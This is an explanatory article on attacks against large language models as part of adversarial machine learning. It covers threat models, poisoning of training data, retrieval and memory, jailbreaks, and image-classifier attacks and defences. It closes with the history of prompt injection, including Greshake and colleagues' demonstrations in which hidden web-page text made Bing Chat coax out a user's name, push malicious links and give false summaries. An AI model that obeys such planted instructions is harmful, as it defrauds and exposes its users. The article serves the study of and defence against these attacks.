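# Attacks on large language models as a branch of adversarial machine learning: prompt injection, poisoning and tool misuse

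## What is attacked: models, applications and the terms used

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, and the field deals with attacks that exploit this difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology reference from the US standards agency NIST, leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity. Stealing the password to a server that runs a spam filter therefore falls outside the field, but feeding the filter misleading examples until it lets junk mail through falls within it.

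The first poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list targeted software that generates signatures for recognising computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Much of the research then focused on image classifiers, which label pictures. Since 2022, a good deal of it has moved to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, readers of a report that an attack worked can't tell whether it required a copy of the model's weights or whether anyone with a web page could carry it out, and these are very different dangers.

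Vassilev and colleagues first sort attackers' goals under the usual headings of computer security. An attacker may try to make the system slow or useless for other people (availability), make it produce outputs of the attacker's choosing (integrity), or extract information it should not reveal (privacy). For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

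An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows all of it, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers know part of the system, for instance the model's design but not its parameters, the numbers set during training. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test how a system holds up in the worst case. They use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, for the same purpose. Shayegani, Mamun and colleagues recount in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) that new defences for earlier kinds of model repeatedly proved weak against adaptive attacks.

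What an attacker can change depends largely on when the attack happens. During training, the attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning, or with the model itself. Once the model is in use, the attacker works through its inputs, for instance with an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the model gives a wrong output. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input.

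Language models don't fit this division neatly, because many of them draw on stores of text that people keep editing long after training ends. Planting a false document in such a store resembles poisoning, since the attacker does it in advance, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) replaces the two periods with eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, including a separate stage for retrieval and memory.

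Nearly every experiment measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack meets its goal. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker gets ten tries at each of a hundred scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each, the success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

### One question on its way through an application

A company might have an in-house help assistant that takes questions from employees. The assistant searches the company's documents, keeps notes about each employee between conversations, opens incoming email and can send email. An employee in customer service types, "What is our refund policy, and can you send it to the customer who wrote in today?"

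This assistant includes a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the application. Before the model runs, the application collects text from several places. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to answer from company documents, keep answers short and not discuss salaries. It then adds a description of the available tools, its stored notes on the employee, the employee's message, and some passages about refunds from the document collection. Finally, it converts all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number.

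From there on, the model works on a single sequence of tokens. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the application picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence. This repeats until the application picks a token that means stop. The longest sequence a model can handle is called its context window, which ranges from about 4,000 tokens to more than a million, according to *AI Security Lecture 1* (Popa, 2026), part of an undergraduate security course at Berkeley. A conversation on the screen is also one long text that the model continues, "still just a sequence of tokens" in the words of *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers.

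Special tokens in the sequence mark where each message begins and whose it is. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models has five roles, which rank in this order when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The "developer" message there is what most people call the system prompt. When the model's output calls for a tool, generation stops. The application runs the tool, appends the result as a new message under the tool's name, and returns the longer sequence to the model to continue. So when the help assistant opens the customer's email, the customer's words join the same sequence as the developer's instructions, with the lowest rank. But according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), models resolve such conflicts through behavior learned in training, with no hard barrier between instructions and data.

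A language model that calls tools over several steps is an agent. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write its next action as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here f is the language model and p is the user's request. Tr_{t−1}, the trajectory, lists the agent's actions so far and their results. M_t is the memory, which here includes the system prompt. The sign ~ means that the action is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The main security concern is everything to the right of the bar, because an outsider may have written some of it. Anything that enters the trajectory at one step is still there at later steps.

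### How the assistant finds its documents

The passages on refunds reached the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers a question by first fetching relevant passages from a collection and giving them to the model. Most RAG systems find these passages using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A separate model produces the embeddings, usually giving similar lists to texts with related meanings.

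In Popa's example, "royal woman" becomes a list of numbers that starts 0.81, 0.12, −0.34, 0.55; "queen" becomes one that starts 0.79, 0.15, −0.31, 0.52; and "pizza" becomes one that starts −0.22, 0.68, 0.44, −0.17. The usual measure of how alike two lists are is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. On these four numbers alone, "royal woman" and "queen" score about 0.999, and "royal woman" and "pizza" about −0.38. Real embeddings typically have between 384 and 3,072 numbers.

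Before anyone asks a question, the application splits the company's documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. When the question about refunds arrives, the application embeds it too and uses top-k retrieval to select the k passages with the closest embeddings, where k is a small number that the developer sets, perhaps five. Retrieval ranks passages only by closeness, regardless of who wrote them, so a false passage about refunds can score as high as a true one.

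### Where an outsider can reach in

Each part of the help assistant has its own way in and its own name for the attack.

| Part of the assistant | What an outsider might do | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish text that the model's maker later collects | Data poisoning |
| Document collection | Get a false or hostile passage into the files the assistant searches | RAG poisoning |
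| Memory | Cause the assistant to store a false or hostile note | Memory poisoning |
| Incoming content | Write an email or web page that the assistant opens | Indirect prompt injection |
| Tools | Get the assistant to use its own email for the attacker's ends | Tool misuse |

These attacks require very different levels of access. Anyone can send the company an email. Adding a passage to its document collection may require an account on the company's systems, but may not if the collection also draws on public web pages. Training data is usually outside the company's control because another firm trained the model, so the company can do little about poisoning of that data except choose its supplier carefully. Natanzi and Tang complain with some reason that "poisoning" is too vague on its own, since the word now applies to training data, document collections, memories and tool descriptions.

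The categories also overlap, and tools differ somewhat from the other four. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, terms that OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* borrows from older security engineering. In the help assistant, the first four rows of the table are sources, and the power to send email is the most obvious sink. Without that power, a planted passage could still produce a wrong answer about refunds, but it could no longer make the assistant email a confidential file to a stranger.

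### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. For example, a customer service employee might talk an assistant into writing something its developer forbids. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text in its input as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or developer. For example, the employee might ask an innocent question, and the assistant might forward internal files because a line in a customer's email told it to. The employee is then one of the victims. This is indirect prompt injection because the instruction came in third-party content.

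Direct prompt injection lies between the two. Users themselves type the text that overrides the developer's instructions. Siu and colleagues distinguish it from a jailbreak by the user's goal. Their example is a customer who gets a service agent to explain a pricing method that the system prompt marks as confidential. The request is not harmful in itself, and an internal auditor might legitimately make it. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the model should refuse to give anyone. A model can therefore be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still fail against injection, since a request to forward a file does not look dangerous.

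Writers often blur these terms. The programmer Simon Willison objected in March 2024 that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Definitions still differ. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. According to SC World, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a subset of injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Two success rates for "prompt injection" may therefore describe different attackers, so comparing them requires first checking who typed the attack text.

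Even the narrower term "indirect injection" is hard to define, because outside content is full of instructions that an assistant ought to follow, such as a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F or a request on a supplier's returns page to attach a form. Siu and colleagues therefore call something an indirect injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. These criteria work well for the recipe but less well for another of their examples, in which a line on a recipe site names a payment method and the agent buys the ingredients with it. They count this as a security breach, although they also consider the purchase to serve the task. Under their formal definition, an action that serves the task passes this particular check whatever source prompted it.

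### A branch of its own?

Researchers have not agreed on which field these attacks belong to. In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues described work on language models as an emerging field within trustworthy machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues place it inside adversarial machine learning, yet they liken the flaw behind many of the attacks to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in software that queries databases. If that comparison holds, some of this work is closer to ordinary software security than to research on image classifiers.

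Seven cases from the published research help show whether attacks on language models differ in kind from earlier adversarial attacks. In the classic case, small pixel changes mislead an image classifier. The other six concern language models: instructions hidden in a web page; the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which measured how often such instructions hijack agents; an experiment that poisoned training data with 250 documents; PoisonedRAG, which put false passages into a knowledge base; false memories that last from one conversation to the next; and EchoLeak, a case of tool misuse in a workplace assistant. These six are an old subject with a new target if the threat models and defences from image classifiers also apply to them; otherwise, there is a case for treating them as a separate branch.

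## Image classifiers: small pixel changes, and the first attempts to do the same with text

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each label it has learned. Many of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

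According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best classifier now labels 99.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In the classical attack, someone takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its colour values too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. The attacker changes only this input, not the training data or the model. In most of the experiments, though, the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model, including every parameter.

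### The experiments of 2013 and 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the picture that would produce that label, settling for a good approximation because the exact answer is hard to compute. They tested networks for handwritten digits, AlexNet (a well-known network for photographs), and a very large network trained on YouTube images. For every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On AlexNet, the typical change to a colour value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", though they showed quite different things.

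Random changes to an image do far less damage than deliberate ones, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

They also found that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, which researchers call transfer. Of the digits they had altered to mislead one small network, 20.3% also misled a second network with a different number of units, while larger random noise never misled it. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who can't inspect a model can build a substitute, attack that, and hope the result carries over.

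Also in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this idea on software that detects malicious PDF files (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*). Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Adding parts to a PDF is easy, but removing them without breaking the file is hard, so the simulated attacker was only allowed to add. After 5 to 10 additions, the simplest kind of detector, which gives each keyword a fixed weight, missed almost every malicious file. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and the detector's verdicts on them could train a substitute detector and do nearly as well as an attacker with full knowledge of the original.

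Biggio and colleagues also altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier took it for a 7. The change was not tiny, since they allowed a total of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. In the PDF case, visibility hardly matters because nobody looks at keyword counts. The limit on changes there reflects the attacker's need to keep the malware working. Invisibility is a requirement of one particular threat model, which is rather unusual in computer security.

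### The attack as a formula

For images, researchers agreed on a simple version of the problem. Let x be the picture, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the picture:

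maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ_i is the change to a single colour value, and ε is the most that any value may change. All 3,072 values may change at once. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight steps up or down for each colour value. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it restricts the largest single change. The main alternative, an ℓ2 limit, restricts the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

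The problem would be pointless without a limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than half of the scale can turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. The limit is only a rough proxy for whether the picture still looks the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness within the limit necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A classifier that fails within 8/255 is not robust, but one that passes may still fail on some other harmless alteration.

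The gradient makes the attacker's problem manageable. For each of the 3,072 values, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. Training software already computes gradients for the model's parameters and can compute them for the picture in the same way, so an attacker with white-box knowledge doesn't need to guess which pixels matter.

### How invisible changes add up

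It may still seem odd that eight steps out of 255 can turn a cat into a truck. The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who start with the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Suppose that a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "not a cat". If the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε, and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε, all the small effects point the same way. The total falls by

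ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean size of the weights, ignoring their signs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96.

Many linear classifiers use the logistic function to turn the total into a probability. A total of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that the picture shows a cat. The attack lowers the total to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the label flips, although no colour value has moved by more than about 3% of the scale. If the attacker instead raised or lowered each value at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights that all have size 0.01, the total would typically shift by only about 0.017, which is 55 times less than in the attack. This agrees with what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they added random noise.

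The shift also grows in proportion to n, while the limit on each value stays the same. So a classifier with many inputs can be vulnerable even if each input has very little influence. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they come close, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They supported this with an attack that treats the network as linear and needs only one gradient calculation. With ε at 0.1 on rescaled pictures from CIFAR-10, a network misclassified 87% of the altered pictures and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

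This was strong evidence against the main rival explanation of the time, that deep networks were vulnerable because they were extremely non-linear. It did not settle the matter, and more than a decade later Rando and colleagues still write that the field has struggled to fully understand why these weaknesses exist.

### Adversarial training

One defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network for handwritten digits. Throughout training, they generated new adversarial examples against the current version of the network and trained it to label them correctly. Its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

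They had used their cheap one-step attack, both to train the network and to test it. Mądry and colleagues later found that this can go badly wrong. With larger values of ε, networks learned to cope with the narrow set of pictures that the one-step attack produces, and had no resistance at all to an attack that took several smaller steps. They proposed to train against the strongest attack available and wrote the whole task as a single problem:

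min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from before, and E is the average over pictures and their correct labels. The defender chooses the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible, knowing that the attacker will then choose the worst change for each picture. If the defender could get the loss close to zero for every permitted change, no permitted attack would work.

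For each batch of pictures, the training program first searches for damaging changes, taking several small steps along the gradient while staying within the limit. It then updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but with the altered pictures. This works only if the search comes close to the highest possible loss within the limit, which was not guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at different points but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

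Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with ε = 8/255, gave these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 87.3% |
| Pictures altered against an ordinarily trained copy (7 steps) | 86.0% |
| Pictures altered against a separate copy with adversarial training (7 steps) | 64.2% |
| White-box attack, 1 step | 56.1% |
| White-box attack, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box attack, 20 steps | 45.8% |

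The same network could be called 86% or 46% robust, depending on what the attacker knows and how long the search runs. Mądry and colleagues described their result as significant "but still far from satisfactory".

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and requires more computation. With ordinary training, the same type of network reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures, about eight percentage points higher than with adversarial training. Bunzel found comparable ordinary models for 96 robust CIFAR-10 models, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, some small networks trained adversarially ended up giving every picture the same label. The method needs more computation because every training step includes an attack. With the usual ten-step attack, a training step takes about nine times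 as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a particular picture is safe from attack, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a defence that comes with a proof. Researchers call a classifier certifiably robust if they can prove that its label stays the same for every change up to some size, whatever method an attacker uses.

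Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, its noisy copies still look much like those of the original, because the noise is far larger than the alteration. Each label's share of the copies can therefore change only a little, and a label with a large enough lead will remain the most common.

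Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how large the alteration may be. The label stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, the leading label gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. They also proved that nobody can promise a larger radius from these probabilities alone. There is one practical catch. The program can only estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so each guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user sets, not with complete certainty.

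They also tested the method on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with a thousand classes. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified label for 49% of the pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67%. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share was 12% and accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44%.

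A radius of 0.5 is small. It lets an attacker change a single colour value by about 127 steps out of 255, but each value can change much less if the attacker spreads the change over the picture. Moving every value in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12, some 24 times the certified radius. The proof is valid, but it covers only a small part of the changes allowed by the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 per value.

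### Defences that failed

Researchers proposed many other defences, and most did badly once someone tested them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding random steps or operations with no proper gradient. Pictures that produced wrong labels still existed within the limit, but the standard search could no longer find them.

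Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model in each original paper. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, as proposed by Mądry and colleagues, was one of the two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its inventors' claims.

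An early hint of this problem came from the PDF experiments of 2013, in which neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than simpler detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient was close to zero, which stopped the attack's search almost immediately. When they changed the search's objective, the networks' advantage shrank.

Athalye and colleagues also listed results that should make a defender suspicious. A search with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one with none. An attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. If any of these expectations fails, the test is probably too weak, and the defence may not work.

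After this, the share of new defences that their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks reduced accuracy well below the published figure in every case, and for most of the defences to the level of a model with no defence.

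They needed no new techniques to do this. The original tests had fallen short mainly because people reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence and did not adapt it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. Their sample was not random, since they picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so "13 out of 13" is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. They also allow that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. But peer reviewers at good conferences had accepted every one of these papers, and in all but one case the inventors agreed that the new attack worked. (In the remaining case they didn't reply.)

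The defender has the harder job here, because one successful attack refutes a defence, and a defender without a proof can only report that nobody has found such an attack yet.

### The best result so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tracks which defences work. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures the model still labels correctly. Because a fixed test can't replace adaptive attacks, the site also accepts these from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has shown.

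When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model under the limit of 8/255 had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its method, from *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024), takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small fluctuations in its internal signals around their averages. None of the 98 models that Bunzel counted in this category was newer than 2024.

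That is a large gain over the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017, especially since AutoAttack is a somewhat tougher test than theirs. But after seven more years of work, an attacker can still make the best model fail on about a quarter of these small pictures. Progress has also required a lot of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues, who reached 74% shortly before, trained their model on 300 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10.

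To estimate how much further the same approach could go, they also trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. According to these curves, robust accuracy rises slowly and then levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. A larger budget alone won't change that estimate, though a better training method could.

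The ceiling is 90% because the attack sometimes alters a picture so that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had misled their best model, and estimated that people, too, would be right on only about 90% of pictures under this attack. People disagreed, for example, about what one altered photograph of a horse showed. So a limit of 8/255 does not always keep a change harmless, at least on pictures this small and when the attack targets a network that is already fairly robust. The study was small, but it suggests that the realistic target is about 90%, which leaves a gap of 15 points rather than 25.

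### From pixels to text

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which the literature calls alignment. In 2023 researchers asked whether a gradient search could find jailbreaks that get around this training, just as it finds images that fool a classifier. Adversarial examples for text already existed, and HotFlip, a method for attacking text classifiers, dates from 2017. But text classifiers, like image classifiers, choose from a fixed list of labels, while a chatbot can write anything.

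Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the methods then available for searching for attack text were too weak to break aligned models reliably. But when they tested models that accept pictures along with text, small changes to a picture easily made the models write abusive or otherwise harmful text that they would not normally produce.

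When the search methods failed, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues looked for attack text by brute force and found some that the methods had missed. The failures were therefore not evidence that alignment training works well for text. Attacks on image classifiers had similarly missed harmful inputs when defences obscured the gradients. The researchers predicted that better search methods might give an attacker as much control through text as through pictures.

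Part of that prediction came true within weeks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find suffixes, strings of text that a user adds to the end of a request, that got chatbots to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Some suffixes worked for many different requests, and they transferred between chatbots. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same kind of transfer between models that classify handwritten digits ten years earlier. In both cases, transfer means that keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it.

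Even so, the search is much harder in text than in images, partly because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token slightly. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and software can compute a gradient for those numbers, but the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Replacing one token with another changes the numbers by a large amount, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect.

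With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a string of 20, there are about a million ways to replace a single token. To find the best replacement with certainty, an attacker would have to run the model about a million times, and this would improve only one token. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a single gradient calculation gives the direction in which to move all 3,072 values, and it takes about as much computing as a few runs of the model. The strongest test in the table above used 20 such steps. Practical searches on text try only a small fraction of the possible replacements, so they may miss the best ones.

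Searching for an attack is easier with pictures than with text, even though there are far more possibilities, because the gradient reliably shows which way to change each colour value. There are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. If each colour value can change by at most 8/255, it can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3,780 versions of one small picture.

The other difficulty is measuring success. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it produces a wrong label, and the loss measures how close the attacker is to getting one. No formula measures whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so researchers use a proxy, such as the probability that the answer opens with words of agreement. The proxy is imperfect because a model may agree and then write something useless, or give a harmful answer that opens in some other way.

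These obstacles remain. A 2026 paper by Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many image defences, describes automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Such searches tend to produce gibberish, while the strongest attacks on language models often come from people writing ordinary sentences. Against image classifiers, automated attacks consistently beat anything a person could devise, so a defender can get a fair idea of the worst case by running a strong search suited to the defence. A failed search is weaker evidence that a language model is safe, because a person may still succeed.

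## Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in a web page

The first prompt injections were written in ordinary English. The Decoder reported that the data scientist Riley Goodside posted several of them on Twitter on 12 September 2022. He had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to translate some English text into French. The text contained an instruction to write something silly instead, and GPT-3 followed it. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model should translate it regardless.

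Simon Willison named the attack within a day. Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers were already building commercial software on GPT-3 by joining their own instruction to whatever text a user supplied. Anyone who could supply text could therefore try to replace the instruction. Three days later, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to publish its instructions and to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

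At least one company, Preamble, had found the weakness earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published the report that September.

Perez and Ribeiro published early measurements in November 2022 in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and added hostile user input to each. In 58.6% of attempts, they got the model to print a hateful sentence of their choice instead of doing its task. With a harmless sentence the rate was 70%, so a filter that looks for harmful content would miss many successful attacks. They got the model to reveal the application's prompt in at most 23.6% of attempts. Of the five versions of GPT-3 they compared, the newest was the most vulnerable, at 58.6%, while the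 other four ranged from 14% to 31%.

### When somebody else wrote the text

In all these cases, the attacker was the person typing. By early 2023, chatbots had begun to read web pages for their users, and in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if a stranger had put instructions in one of those pages. They called this indirect prompt injection. In their threat model, the attacker wants to control what another person's assistant says or does, and only needs to place text where the assistant will read it, without having a copy of the model or a conversation with it.

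Greshake and colleagues tested three kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in the browser. They put the hostile text in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that the browser does not display. The second was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. For this test, they put the text in a comment inside a software package. The third was a mock assistant they built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. The assistant read hostile text in emails, in its own stored notes and in a hidden comment on an imitation Wikipedia page.

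They sorted the possible harms into six kinds and demonstrated each of them:

| Kind of harm | What happened in the demonstrations | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxed a user into giving a real name and put it in a link to the attacker | Bing Chat, mock assistant |
| Fraud | The chatbot announced a free gift card and asked the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
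| Malware | The chatbot recommended a malicious link; the assistant emailed the hostile text to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; mock assistant |
| Intrusion | The assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server, or picked up the attack again from its memory | Mock assistant |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gave false summaries, left out a newspaper and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
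| Availability | The chatbot timed out, or returned links without any answer | Bing Chat |

In one session with Bing Chat, the hidden text contained a goal and an instruction not to raise suspicion, but no script for the conversation. The researchers played a journalist who had asked about the weather. The chatbot asked friendly questions about the user's work, and then whether the user wrote under a real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with a personal code made from that name. The chatbot added the flattery and the community itself.

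Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure success rates. They left that to later work, explaining that a rate would depend on what users ask, how a long conversation develops and how convincing the result is. Their remarks suggest that reliability varied a good deal. Bing Chat often kept following the hidden text throughout a conversation, while an attack meant to stop it from searching worked often but not consistently. Injections into Copilot were very sensitive to context and became much less effective inside larger programs.

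The tests also did not cover getting a page into the search results or persuading someone to open it, which a real attacker would have to do. The mock assistant's search tool returned prepared pages, and the pages for Bing Chat were files on the researchers' own computers, since they did not want to expose other people to live attacks. The researchers also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant in which other researchers later found EchoLeak.

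One working example is enough to show that text on a web page can redirect a commercial chatbot, and Greshake and colleagues had several, which they reported to OpenAI and Microsoft. Many of the attacks worked on the first try, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed. Most of the experiments on image classifiers, by contrast, assumed an attacker with white-box knowledge of the model.

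### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Indirect prompt injection works partly because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) see this as the latest case of an old flaw, in which commands and content travel over the same channel. Early payphones signalled to the telephone exchange that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 hertz tone down the line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so callers could fake the signal and make free calls. Phone companies fixed the flaw by separating the signals from the voices.

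The other part of the cause is training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, a step called instruction tuning. In ordinary instruction tuning, no example teaches the model to ignore an instruction, so it learns to act on instructions wherever they appear. Chen, Piet and colleagues consider this a core contributor to the problem, and note that models that don't understand instructions are not susceptible to prompt injection.

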